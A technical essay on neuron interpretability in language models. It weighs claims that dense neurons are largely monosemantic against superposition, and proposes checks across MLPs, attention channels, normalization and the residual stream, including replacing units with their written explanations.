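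Under superposition, features share a neuron because there are too few neurons and the features rarely occur together, so their pairing is largely arbitrary, whereas under recursive generalization they share it because they are related. If the pairing is arbitrary, training the same model from another random start should produce different pairs. If related features are paired, similar pairs should keep appearing, and the later meaning should usually have developed from the earlier one.

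The essay's strongest evidence comes from image models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, while the large ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. This is the opposite of what superposition predicts for a network with too few neurons.

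The result may not carry over to language. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about 1,000 categories, each fairly common in its training data, while many features of language are very rare.

### Finding one description for cats and cars

The most famous polysemantic neuron, also in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as detecting V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revised essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

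People can find something in common between almost any two things, so a unifying description needs to predict new cases to be credible. This one does reasonably well, since the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table but not to a Doberman's face. *I Can See Everything*, thezvi's commentary on the essay, quotes Cammarata's account of a similar case, a language neuron that he first took for an arbitrary mixture. It responded mostly to "pr", but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali gave a similar answer.

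Both cases show that a neuron can look polysemantic because the observer missed the connection, but not how often this happens. Artificially merged neurons would be a useful control here too. If the same judge also finds one main job for many of the merged neurons, an estimate of 90% is weak evidence that the real ones are monosemantic.

### Why 1.7% and 70% are not like for like

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% he could interpret in 2023. Since the model is the same and the sampling error on 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points, nearly all of the difference must come from the tools and what counts as a success.

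The 1.7% was the share of all 307,200 neurons for which GPT-4's explanation predicted activations with a correlation above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining about half the variance. This version of the score was generous because the test text included the passages that activated each neuron most. On random text alone, Bills and colleagues found that only 0.2% of neurons passed. The new figure comes from a different test, which checks whether a neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can pass either test and fail the other.

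Suppose a neuron activates at equal strength on 100 tokens in a large body of text. All 100 concern the Titanic, but the neuron is silent on another 300 tokens about the ship. If a scorer given the explanation "the Titanic" predicts activity on all 400, the correlation is

100 / √(100 × 400) = 0.5

The neuron fails the 2023 test, although everything that activates it is about the same thing. A neuron for "cats or cars" responds to two unrelated things but passes, because that explanation can predict its activations perfectly.

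Some readers compared the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B. That comparison is worse because the model and the unit also change, and thezvi warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. Researchers could measure how much of the change comes from better tools by applying the 2023 score to new explanations of the same 500 neurons. To learn whether newer models are more monosemantic, they would have to run the new audit on both GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B with the same definition.

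### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata's essay partly concedes the point about definitions. It says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing, but that the exact number matters little for interpretability compared with why things share a neuron. That may be a fair position for studying one network, but it doesn't help much with comparing two, because the percentages are the results being compared.

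Nanda also told the newspaper that it may be possible to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. A neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with one for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons with two poles each, so even if only 2–4% of poles remain unexplained, that is roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

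Chris Potts also objected that many examples do not replace a rigorous evaluation, and Jacob Hilton argued that the circuits still need explaining. Potts's objection applied fully in October, when the essay's language-model figures were preliminary, but Goodfire has since published the technical paper that the essay promised.

### The technical paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, so it doesn't directly test the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B. It also makes a more modest claim, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic and that the strong activations of a typical neuron serve a small set of functions.

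To find those functions, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron in a given context and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped contexts with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. Grouping by connections avoids having to guess whether two topics are related, and it could be applied identically to a candidate and a baseline. But a rare mode can still be unrelated to the main one, as in one of the paper's examples, a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode.

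AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although random text is an easy contrast. *Sparse Transformer* reports 87% for a model designed to have sparse neurons, but the two studies used different tools and test passages. A dense model examined with the newest tools can therefore appear more monosemantic than a candidate examined with older ones, even if the reverse is true.

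All of these results are strongest for strong activations. The neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the loss by 2.9%, which the researchers call modest.

A 2.9% increase in loss is large when the goal is to match a dense model. For the dense model in the earlier worked example, with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.53 nats, it would be 0.073 nats, which the same formula converts to a compute multiplier of (0.713/0.786)^5.6 ≈ 0.58. A network trained from the start without the weak activations might avoid some of this increase. But the version tested here, with the cleaner activations, is measurably less capable than the original model that people want to match, so a fair score has to include the weak activations too.

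*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a later analysis, suggests that the sparsity is less extreme than it sounds. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, or 7.8%, but left the model's shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. Counting the shared expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs about 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

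The researchers' choice of text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, notes that one aim of interpretability is to anticipate behavior in unexpected situations. A description that works on ordinary text might miss a mode that appears only on unusual prompts.

### Circuits built from ordinary neurons

Hilton's objection concerns how neurons work together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits made of MLP neurons with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. In this kind of comparison, researchers use gradients to estimate how much each node (a neuron or a feature) affects the output on a task, keep the nodes with the largest effects, and check how much of the model's behavior those nodes reproduce. Earlier work found that neuron circuits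 needed far more nodes than feature circuits.

Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits were about as sparse and as faithful as circuits made of autoencoder features, after two changes to the earlier method. They used the neurons themselves instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, whose axes are arbitrary. They also estimated effects with a rule that handles the network's nonlinear steps better.

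On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior. Other questions required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented single steps in this process, such as finding the state, and altering them could change the answer.

This is good evidence that dense neurons are more useful for tracing computation than many researchers had assumed. It is weaker evidence about what those neurons mean, because a neuron in a sparse circuit for one task may do something unrelated in another, as Gao and colleagues found for some nodes in their weight-sparse models. It also affects how to interpret their 16-fold difference in circuit size. If a dense model's circuits shrink when researchers choose better nodes and a better search, any comparison of circuit sizes has to use the best available method for the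 dense baseline.

Another approach is to look at what a neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the same token, "John", for two unrelated prompts, one about a password cracker called John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

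This figure covers only concepts contributed "at once", so a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another would not add to the 1%. Yet polysemanticity usually means responding to different features in different texts. Shone and Dunlap's measure would also count the "John" neuron as clean, while a measure based on inputs would give it two meanings.

### Whether dense models become cleaner as they improve

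If dense neurons become more monosemantic with scale, a candidate's advantage over dense models will shrink even if its compute multiplier stays constant. If they become less monosemantic, that advantage will be greatest at the largest sizes, where candidates are hardest to train.

Two papers from 2024 reach opposite conclusions about whether monosemantic neurons hurt performance. Wang, Di and colleagues proposed in *Learning from Emergence* that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. They designed a training method that suppresses these neurons and reported better results on language, image and physics-simulation tasks. Yan, Xiang and colleagues found in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* that this conclusion did not hold when they changed the model. During preference training, which adjusts a model toward answers that people prefer, monosemanticity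 rose along with capability. Adding a penalty for correlated features improved the results of that training.

The papers reach different conclusions, but both could be right because they measure different things at different stages of training. Wang and colleagues score a neuron by how far an activation lies from the neuron's average, relative to its usual variation. A neuron that responds rarely and strongly to both cats and cars would look monosemantic by this measure. Yan and colleagues use low correlation between features as a proxy for monosemanticity. But a neuron for cats and cars would be uncorrelated with a neuron for French and tax law, even though both are polysemantic. Neither paper shows how the number of meanings per neuron changes with capability.

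More recent measurements of sparsity are mixed too. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each needed per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same pattern appeared in all four families of dense models, though the rise in number varied from 1.4-fold to 20-fold. So a given neuron in a large model matters on a smaller share of tokens, which leaves more room for it to specialize, but explaining any one prediction involves more neurons. The study is self-published and doesn't score the neurons' meanings. A planned follow-up would label neurons to test the 90% estimate.

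Elhage and colleagues' blind ratings of dense models showed no clear trend with size. Cammarata thinks larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognize. His figures of 70% for GPT-2 XL and 90% for Qwen3-32B would fit that view, but they are not directly comparable because one is a percentage of neurons and the other of poles.

### Choosing which definition to test

Some studies still find dense neurons highly polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most important for a particular concept consistently respond to other concepts, often at different strengths. *NeuronScope* breaks a neuron's activations into simple conditions and groups similar ones. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method found about five groups per neuron. One example neuron has a group for causes and another for prepositions. Cammarata might well count this as one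 function with offshoots.

The disagreement is easier to see by applying several definitions to the same neurons. The third neuron in the table is hypothetical.

| What has to have one meaning | "iy", "diy", "do it yourself" | V shapes, including cats and cars | French at one pole, tax law at the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pole, with related offshoots allowed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The whole neuron, if a chain of related meanings connects everything | Passes | Passes | Fails |
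| The whole neuron, if every two meanings are directly related | Fails | Passes | Fails |

The second row is easy to abuse because a long enough chain can connect almost anything. The third row is stricter but still needs a judge to decide what "directly related" means.

If Cammarata's estimate is right, most of Qwen3-32B already counts as monosemantic under the first definition. A candidate model can then improve on it by at most about 10 percentage points, and the answer to whether a largely monosemantic model can match a dense one is trivially yes, because the dense model is itself largely monosemantic. This doesn't refute the superposition argument, which concerns a model that keeps unrelated features apart over the full range of activations. As the title of the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* indicates, features can also share directions that don't belong to any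 single neuron.

The result of a test is in doubt only if the test defines "monosemantic" in a way that dense neurons often fail and some candidate might meet. Builders who claim monosemantic units should name that definition before either model is scored. Otherwise they could call dense neurons polysemantic by the definition in the third row and their own units monosemantic by the one in the first.

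## Checking normalization, attention and the residual stream for hidden polysemanticity

A definition of "monosemantic" also has to specify which parts of the network it covers, and most of the scores so far cover only MLP neurons. In a standard transformer with a d-dimensional residual stream, each layer's MLP has 8d² weights in two matrices, and its attention has 4d² weights in four matrices, which compute the queries, keys, values and output. A test that scores only neurons therefore leaves out a third of the layer's weights, as well as the embeddings. In GPT-2 Small, the MLPs hold less than half of the 124 million parameters, attention holds 23% and the embeddings hold 32%. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention makes up only 19% of each layer, because several heads share the same keys and values and the MLP has a third matrix.

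Monet, MoE-X and Schug's layers constrain only the MLPs. If mixing features lowers the loss, training may move the mixing to the unconstrained parts of the model. The dense baseline has these parts too, so researchers need to run every check on both models. If the candidate's attention mixes features as much as the dense model's does, the candidate is only partly monosemantic. If its attention mixes them more, the constraint has probably moved some of the mixing instead of removing it.

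### Normalization and weak activations

In SoLU models, an extra LayerNorm restored activations that the softmax had suppressed. Most transformers lack this step and instead normalize the residual stream each time a layer reads it. This is less risky because an MLP output that is weak compared with the rest of the stream stays weak after rescaling. The risk is greater when a model normalizes each layer's output separately. Google's Gemma 3 models do this before adding the output to the residual stream, so an MLP with only weak activations can contribute as much as one with strong activations.

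One check is to score the activations after normalization. LayerNorm complicates this because it subtracts the average, which gives silent neurons nonzero values whenever other neurons are active. Dividing each activation by the layer's standard deviation at that position, without subtracting the average, keeps silent neurons at zero and still shows which weak activations LayerNorm enlarges.

Another check is to set all activations below some cutoff to zero at once, rather than one neuron at a time, and measure the rise in loss. If LayerNorm restores suppressed features, as Elhage and colleagues suspected, the loss should rise mostly at positions where no neuron is strongly active. A rise spread evenly over all positions would suggest that the weak activations matter for some other reason.

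The most direct check is to train both models without normalization, but researchers have managed this mainly in small models. Dynamic Tanh, a recent replacement for normalization by Zhu and colleagues, applies tanh(αx) to each number separately. Like LayerNorm, it enlarges weak signals relative to strong ones, because tanh flattens large values. In the earlier SoLU example, the feature with its own neuron was about seven times as strong as the spread-out one. Tanh with α = 1 reduces that ratio to two, while LayerNorm makes the features equally strong.

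### What removing LayerNorm costs

Removing LayerNorm from a trained model is easier. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced LayerNorm's per-position standard deviation with a constant. This makes the operation linear, so a weak vector stays weak. Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke GPT-2 Small beyond repair, but replacing them one at a time, with training in between, worked after about 500 million tokens.

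Removing GPT-2's LayerNorms raised its loss by 0.03 nats on OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset, and by 0.05 nats on the Pile, a broader dataset, compared with a GPT-2 that had similar extra training but kept its LayerNorms. Heimersheim estimates that a 0.05-nat increase is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million, and doesn't expect developers of production models to accept that.

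*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats, compared with a model that was fine-tuned for the same number of steps but kept its LayerNorms. The filtered version of the Pile leaves out passages with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, such as control characters.

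| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.017 | 128 |

The last figure comes from a tiny share of the text, where the largest model was extremely confident and wrong. Its median loss on the Pile was 1.09 nats, against 1.01 for the original GPT-2 XL. Comparisons that use this method should therefore report medians as well as averages.

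Longer fine-tuning did not close the gaps. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) instead gradually removes every LayerNorm except the final one. It reports losses in the same range for all four sizes.

These experiments show that GPT-2 can adapt to losing LayerNorm with a modest rise in loss on familiar text. They don't show whether LayerNorm had been restoring weak features, because fine-tuning may have reorganized the models. Applying the same removal to a candidate and its dense baseline could test this better. If loss rises by 0.02 nats in the dense model and 0.10 in the candidate, the candidate probably depended on rescaling.

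Some neurons affect predictions only through normalization. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues examined three neurons in the last MLP that raise or lower the scores of all tokens about equally, which by itself doesn't change the probabilities. But these neurons also change the length of the residual stream vector, so the final LayerNorm rescales everything else in it and makes the prediction more or less confident. After the researchers removed the LayerNorms, fixing these neurons at their average values no longer affected the loss. Scoring neurons by the tokens they directly promote would miss this effect on confidence.

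### Heads with several jobs and jobs with several heads

A head turns the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much the first position attends to the second. The head then moves an average of the values, weighted by attention, to the first position. Each coordinate of the queries and keys is a query–key channel, and each coordinate of the values is a value channel. Each head in GPT-2 Small has 64 query–key channels and 64 value channels.

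The clearest polysemantic head comes from Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had studied it because it helps measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the head on ordinary text and found two other jobs, which a test using only line breaks would have missed. In the year 1776, which the model reads as the tokens "1" and "776", the head attends from the second token to the first. In long words, it attends from one piece to another, such as from "ability" back to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three jobs.

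Another head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, has a broader role. On ordinary text, it finds and copies content that the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues guess that this head is monosemantic, but they couldn't describe it precisely enough to test the description on every example.

Showing that several heads share one job is harder. *Summing Up the Facts*, a 2024 study of factual recall, began as a search for real examples but still listed finding them as future work. Later that year, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* described a feature for questions that start with "Which", to which three heads each contributed more than 10%.

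Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this more broadly in *Progress on Attention* by replacing an attention layer with 100,000 sparse features, each of which could use its own mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. The restricted features also looked worse and more often linked unrelated tokens. The researchers consider these preliminary results moderate evidence of superposition across heads. However, the unrestricted version has more parameters per feature, which may explain part of its advantage.

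They also found that one sparse autoencoder for the values of two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. This is weaker evidence of superposition, because the number would also halve if both layers read the same features from the residual stream and no head mixed anything. Separate autoencoders would count each feature twice, while a joint one would count it once.

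*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 12 attention heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small trained ones. Each small head writes in a single direction, and only 64 act on any token. About a quarter of them corresponded to work that several original heads had shared. The rest still had to fit into the 12 original heads, which means hundreds per head, but that number depends on the total of 6,000, which the researchers chose. Because the small heads imitate a dense model's attention, the result doesn't show whether a language model trained with such heads from the start would be as capable as a dense one.

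Because heads can share jobs, it is also risky to test them by removing one at a time. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats a name from earlier in a text. To stop the repetition, they had to change what 3 to 10% of the model's heads attended to. Once they had frozen the attention of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, so they suspect that later heads normally compensate when some heads stop attending to the name. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that sharpening one head's attention often made the model worse when the other heads were active, which also suggests that heads depend on one another.

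### Mixing within query–key channels

A single head can also combine several reasons for attending to the same token. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicts "Sue". Kamath and colleagues traced this to two separate matches in the same heads, one between "Mary" and "the token after Mary", and one between two features for the names of aunts and uncles. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt feature, contributed little. Both matches help the heads find the right name, so they may serve a single function, but a single query–key channel couldn't represent them separately.

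Limited capacity also pushes query–key channels toward representing several relations each. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) analyzes how many relations between tokens these channels can represent. When a model must represent much more than it has dimensions for, spreading the relations over many heads reduces interference, but heads with too few channels fail.

Attempts to give each match a single channel have gone badly so far. Jermyn et al. could not reproduce a model's attention accurately with a reasonable number of one-dimensional matches, and suspect that this is impossible. He et al. also got clearly worse results when they reduced the number of query–key channels. Neither group trained a language model under this restriction, so their results don't show how much it would reduce capability. They suggest, however, that a candidate with one meaning per query–key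 channel would be harder to build than one with monosemantic neurons.

### Scoring attention channels like neurons

To compare attention with the MLPs, researchers need a number that plays the part of a neuron's activation. For value channel c at position i, it is

aᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j and vⱼ is the channel's value at position j. For a query–key channel, the number belongs to a pair of positions:

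sᵢⱼ = qᵢ kⱼ / √m

where m is the number of query–key channels in the head. Adding the same amount to every sᵢⱼ for one query doesn't change where the head attends, so researchers should first subtract the average over all the positions available to that query.

| | Neuron | Value channel | Query–key channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scorer judges | A marked token | A marked token, with the earlier tokens that contributed most | A marked pair of tokens |
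| Cases to explain | One or two signs | Two signs | Four combinations of signs |
| Silent example to compare with | A token with the same pattern of marks | The same, with sources equally far away | A pair of tokens equally far apart |

The combinations of signs matter because two negative numbers have a positive product. A channel could match French with French when both numbers are positive, and code with code when both are negative. An explainer shown only cases where both numbers are positive would miss that the channel also matches code.

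With these definitions, researchers can use the same bands, passages and pass mark as for neurons. Results from He and colleagues suggest this is practical. The team compared automated scores for their small heads with scores for sparse autoencoder features in 24 layer-by-layer tests. The small heads did better in six, worse in three and about the same in the rest. Both kinds of unit scored lower in deeper layers, perhaps because they were more polysemantic there or because the scorer couldn't follow connections over long distances.

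A dense model's raw channels are arbitrary, because rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves every dot product unchanged. These channels would score worse than almost any candidate's, so a fair test needs a better set for the dense model. Researchers could use singular value decomposition, a standard method that finds the perpendicular channels through which a head acts most strongly. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) offers another option, a method that finds low-dimensional signals that heads use to communicate. Researchers should give the dense model whichever set of channels scores best on separate text. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of channels by an amount that depends on position, the pair is a safer unit than the single channel.

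Each kind of unit should have its own pass rate. A layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, 768 value channels and 768 query–key channels. If 90% of the neurons pass and only 20% of the channels do, the pooled rate is still 67%.

Text alone can also mislead the scorer, because a head responds to whatever earlier layers have written at a position. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A scorer that saw only the marked words would probably have called the match random. Showing the scorer which features are active at each position would help, as long as this is done for both models.

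### Crowding in the residual stream

Even if every neuron and channel passes, the features may still overlap in the residual stream. A layer with 262,144 experts, as in Monet, writes its results into a few thousand dimensions. A space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so most of the experts' directions have to overlap.

A short calculation shows by how much. Take N directions of length 1 in d dimensions, and list their dot products in an N × N table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to N. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least N²/d, and this sum equals the sum of all the squared entries. Removing the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives

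average squared overlap ≥ (N − d) / (d(N − 1))

With 262,144 directions in 2,048 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by at least 0.022, so one active unit causes a false reading of about 2% in a typical other direction. If each of 24 such layers runs eight units at equal strength, and the overlaps are unrelated, the combined false reading is about 0.022 × √192, or 0.3. A suitable threshold can usually keep this from activating later units, but they would sometimes activate weakly on unrelated text.

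The units could avoid these small overlaps by sharing 2,048 perpendicular directions, with 128 units on each, but later layers couldn't then tell those 128 units apart. Either way, a network can have monosemantic units and still rely on superposition, so builders need to say whether they claim to have avoided polysemantic units or superposition. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to be stronger in the residual stream than among neurons, because the stream's axes are arbitrary. Even before the first layer, GPT-2 Small has 50,257 token embeddings in 768 dimensions, or about 65 per dimension.

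A check for hidden features has to separate useful information from harmless interference, because crowding alone doesn't show that features are hidden. The input to a later unit is a sum of contributions from earlier units. Researchers can keep the largest, replace the rest with their averages, and measure the loss. If the small contributions are only noise, the loss should stay about the same or fall. If it rises, the small contributions together carry information that a list of the largest would miss. Some of that information may come from ordinary weak evidence, so researchers should compare the result with the dense model's, keeping the same share of the input in both.

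### Codes made of several units

Units that seem monosemantic when examined one at a time can also have extra meanings in combination. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a post by a researcher developing an architecture based on Monet and PEER, gives an example with two units. The first alone at strength 10 means "dog", the second alone at strength 10 means "cat", and both together mean "bird".

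Ordinary scoring detects this code if birds are common, because the first unit then activates on birds nearly as often as on dogs. Even then, the unit could pass if an explainer labels it "animals". If birds are rare, a scorer that reads only a few dozen passages may not encounter any.

The author of the post suggests comparing how often units are active together with what independence predicts. If the first unit is active on a share p₁ of tokens, the second on p₂, and both on p₁₂, the comparison is

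lift = p₁₂ / (p₁ p₂)

Independent units have a lift of 1. If two units are each active on 1% of tokens and both are active on 0.3%, their lift is 30. Units for "Paris" and "France" could easily have the same lift, because texts that mention one often mention the other, so a high lift alone doesn't show that two units form a code.

The test can also fail in the other direction, by missing a meaning that two units carry together. Suppose 9% of tokens are about dogs, 9% about cats, 1% about birds and 81% about none of them. One unit is active on dogs and birds, and the other on cats and birds. Each is active on 10% of tokens, and both are active on 1%, as independence predicts. The lift is therefore 1, even though the two units together represent birds.

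Candidates that run a fixed number of units per token need a different baseline, because choosing one unit leaves fewer places for the others. Researchers can build this baseline by shuffling the activations while preserving how often each unit is active and how many units are active on each token. Testing large candidates also takes a lot of text. If a model runs 12 of 262,144 units on each token and uses them equally often, any given pair would be active together by chance only about twice in a billion tokens. That is enough to detect pairs that occur together far more often than chance, but not pairs that avoid each other.

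A better test would use the lift only to find pairs worth checking. For each pair, a scorer would read passages that strongly activate both units and judge whether each unit's explanation fits. The explanations "Paris" and "France" would both fit their shared passages. "Dog" and "cat" would both fail on a passage about birds, which would reveal that the two units together encode birds. The test should not flag ordinary composition, such as units for "red" and "car" both being active on a red car. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, which treats composition and superposition as competing strategies.

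Units can also depend on each other in groups of three or more, which tests of pairs can miss. Suppose two units are each active half the time, independently, and a third is active exactly when one of them is active without the other. Any two of the three are independent, so testing pairs would find nothing, even though any two determine the third. Probing with k neurons can find larger combinations, but only for concepts that someone has thought to label. In the animal example, the best single unit identifies birds with a precision of only 10%, while the pair identifies them perfectly. If a candidate has many concepts like this compared with its dense baseline, it is probably storing them in combinations.

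## Replacing the model's units by their explanations

Checks for weak activations, attention channels and combined codes each look for one kind of hidden meaning, so a candidate can pass them all and still hide meanings in some other way. A more general test replaces each unit's activation with the value its explanation predicts, runs the whole model on new text, and measures the loss. If the explanations omit something the model uses, the loss should rise, wherever in the model the omission lies. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed this test to measure how much performance a model loses when it uses only the parts people can interpret.

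Two units may mean "dog" and "cat" when active alone but "bird" when active together. If their explanations are "dog" and "cat", both predicted values are zero in a passage about birds. Later layers then get no information about birds from these units, and the model's predictions get worse, even if nobody suspected that the two units together encoded "bird".

The test measures whether explanations are complete, so a neuron fully explained as "cats or cars" would pass despite having two meanings. To test for monosemanticity, researchers first need a blind judge to reduce each explanation to its best single meaning. They must then replace every kind of unit, because any unit that keeps its real value also keeps its hidden meanings.

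A capable scorer can distort the test by doing the tested model's task itself. If a late neuron's explanation is "the next word is John", the scorer has to predict the next word, and a scorer that predicts better than the tested model could even lower the loss. Researchers can detect this by also measuring how far the model's predictions move from the original ones.

### Why recovering 90% of the loss can be a poor result

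Researchers often report the result as a fraction of loss recovered:

fraction recovered = (L_ablated − L_replaced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_original is the intact model's loss, L_replaced is the loss with the predicted values, and L_ablated is the loss after removing the units' information, usually by setting the units to zero.

Suppose the dense model with 1 billion parameters from the earlier example has its usual loss of 2.53 nats. Setting the units to zero raises the loss to 6.03, while replacing them with their predicted values raises it only to 2.88. The fraction recovered is 3.15/3.50, or 90%. But the remaining gap of 0.35 nats corresponds, under the scaling formula, to a compute multiplier of (0.713/1.063)^5.6 ≈ 0.11, so a dense model with about a tenth of the compute would reach the same loss of 2.88.

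| Fraction recovered | Remaining gap (nats) | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 95% | 0.175 | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.035 | 0.76 |
| 99.9% | 0.0035 | 0.97 |

The fraction recovered makes the explanations look better than they are, because a model with its units set to zero performs so badly that even crude predictions recover most of the difference. A higher ablated loss would raise the score further. If it were 10.03 instead of 6.03, the same explanations would recover 95%.

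In 2024, Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million features. This recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the modified model performed only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The autoencoder used the features' real activations, so written explanations of the same features would probably have done worse.

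### Rewriting one layer in plain English

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used written explanations for the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They first replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider sparse network trained to produce the same output from the same input. The transcoder had 32,768 units, of which 32 were active on any token. This replacement alone raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data.

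A language model then wrote a one-sentence explanation of each unit. A second model, Llama 3 8B, read each explanation alongside a passage and rated how strongly the unit should respond to the passage's last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled these ratings to match each unit's usual distribution of activations, kept the 32 largest, and ran the rest of the model on them.

Replacing every transcoder unit by its explanation raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on 10 to 15% of the data. Setting the sparse units' output to zero gave about the same loss, so the explanations recovered almost none of it. Measured in compute, though, this result is close to the GPT-4 result, which recovered 98.2% of the loss. The fractions recovered differ so much because removing one small MLP raises the loss far less than removing the residual stream.

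The main problem was false positives. If each explanation correctly rejects 99% of the tokens on which its unit is silent, about 330 units are still wrongly active on every token, ten times the number that should be active. The actual explanations rejected only about 80%. Reducing the errors to about three per token would require a rejection rate of 99.99%. A balanced accuracy of 0.995 would therefore be excellent for a single unit but can be far too low for running the model.

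Rescaling the ratings removed many false positives but also many correct activations. Without rescaling, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. The result also depended on how many examples Paulo and Belrose used to calibrate the rescaling. The explanations did beat zeroing when they used the true distribution on the test passages, but that gives the predictions information from the test.

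Gao and colleagues had tried a less compute-intensive version on GPT-2 Small. Their explanations were short token patterns with wildcards, which a program can match without a language model. The explanations preserved more of the model's performance than a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens, and larger, sparser autoencoders did better. A similar baseline would make a good null control for a candidate. Researchers would predict each unit's value from the current token alone, and a written explanation should predict it better.

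### On, off, or how much

Many explanations specify when a unit is active but not how strongly. Recall the neuron that activates at strength 10 on 200 tokens about music, and at strength 2 on another 400 tokens about music and 400 about tax law. If the explanation is only "music", the best prediction for all 600 music tokens is their average activation, 4.7. The squared error is then 44% of the neuron's total squared activation. With the right strengths on the music tokens, the error would come only from the tax-law tokens and fall to 7%. In an on/off test, we could therefore attribute an error to hidden meanings when it comes mostly from missing strengths.

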